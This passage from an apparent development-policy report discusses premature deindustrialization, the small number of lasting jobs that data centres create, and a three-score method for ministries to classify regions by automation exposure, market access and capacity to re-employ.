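Factories once gave farm workers with little schooling a route to better pay. Dani Rodrik found in *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016) that this route now starts to narrow at much lower incomes. Manufacturing's share of employment peaked in countries such as Britain and Sweden when average income was around $14,000 in 1990 prices, but in India and many African countries it appeared to have peaked at about $700.

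Automation is only one cause, since competition from China and other exporters also closed factories. But automation can allow a factory to succeed without creating many local jobs. Xinshen Diao, Mia Ellis, Margaret McMillan and Rodrik found in *Africa's Manufacturing Puzzle* (2021) that large manufacturers in Tanzania and Ethiopia became more productive without hiring many more people. These firms used much more machinery than expected where labour is so cheap, probably because they had to match the quality of goods made abroad.

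Hagen Kruse and colleagues (2023), in *A Manufacturing (Re)Naissance?*, found that manufacturing's share of employment had risen again in many Asian and African countries since the 2000s. In Africa, much of the growth was in small, unregistered firms, which rarely export or offer secure work.

Lu Ming is more hopeful about services than Rodrik's findings would suggest. They disagree about whether services can raise poor people's incomes as factories did. A shirt factory can sell worldwide and hire until it runs out of workers. A hairdresser can serve only people nearby, and a software firm can export but needs graduates. If services cannot raise incomes as factories did, poor people who leave the countryside for a large city may find only badly paid work there.

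### How many lasting jobs data centres bring

Some regional governments hope to replace lost factory jobs with data centres, which house the computers behind AI and other online services. Construction creates many jobs, but only for a year or two. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other American state, the legislature's audit commission reported in 2024 that a typical building needs about 1,500 workers at the height of construction and about 50 full-time staff afterwards, roughly half of them contractors.

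In 2017 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, gave a higher figure of 157 lasting local jobs, including those at suppliers and shops. Even this would raise the employment rate by only 0.16 percentage points in a district with 100,000 working-age residents, and fifty jobs would raise it by 0.05 points. Good Jobs First, a group that monitors subsidies, calculated in 2016 that 11 large American projects received subsidies averaging almost $2 million per job.

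Good measurements of data centres' local effects are scarce in developing economies. The lasting local gain could be even smaller there if engineers and equipment come from abroad. Where power is short, a data centre may also compete for electricity with factories that employ far more people. Local firms can use AI without a data centre nearby, just as they can use email hosted in another country. Tax revenue is a better reason to accept one, provided that the government has not waived the tax and the owner pays for any new power lines.

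### Sorting regions when data are scarce

A ministry with only a census, a road map and a list of power cuts can still make a useful first classification. It needs three scores for each region:

1. **Exposure.** Weight published exposure scores by the local mix of occupations, separately for generative AI and for robots or farm machines. A census is better than payroll records because it includes informal workers. Where wages are far below the cost of the machine, mark the exposure as a later risk.
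2. **Market access.** Use the earlier measure based on travel times, with each city's population in place of its output, and note the time to the nearest port separately.
3. **Capacity to re-employ.** Combine the variety of local industries with schooling, reliable electricity and the number of employers within an hour's journey.

The Krugman index can measure how varied a region's industries are. Suppose a district has 40% of its workers in garments, 30% in farming and 30% in services, while the rest of the country has 5%, 40% and 55%. The differences are 35, 10 and 25 points, and the index is half their sum, or 0.35. Barreto and colleagues class anything between 0.3 and 0.5 as high specialisation, but they used detailed industry data, and broad categories like these give lower values. A ministry whose census has only broad categories should therefore compare its own regions with one another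 rather than use that range.

The table matches measures to five invented but common types of region.

| Type of region | Main exposure | Market access | Capacity to re-employ | Measures to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large port city | Generative AI | Good | High | Housing, schools and full rights for newcomers; help with first jobs |
| Coastal garment district | Robots at home and abroad | Good | Low | Transport to the nearest city; training for firms that are hiring; a second industry |
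| Inland factory town | Robots and cheaper goods from cities | Poor | Low | Cash transfers; money for public services; help for those who want to leave |
| Soy frontier | Farm machinery | Good for bulk crops, poor for other goods | Low | Public works; schools; electricity for crop processing |
| Remote smallholder district | Low for now | Poor | Low | Electricity, schools and clinics before fast internet |

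The scores will be wrong for some regions. A town may look diverse because it has many industries, even if most of them supply the same mine. Local officials and employers can correct such mistakes before the ministry spends money. But they have a reason to exaggerate their region's problems, so the ministry should publish the scores and explain any changes.

The ministry can also test whether transfers work by phasing them in. If it can afford them in only 20 of 40 similar towns this year, it could choose the 20 by lottery and compare employment, informal work and pay in the two groups. It should keep measuring after the programme expands, because the Bangladeshi subsidies worked in two pilots but failed at scale.
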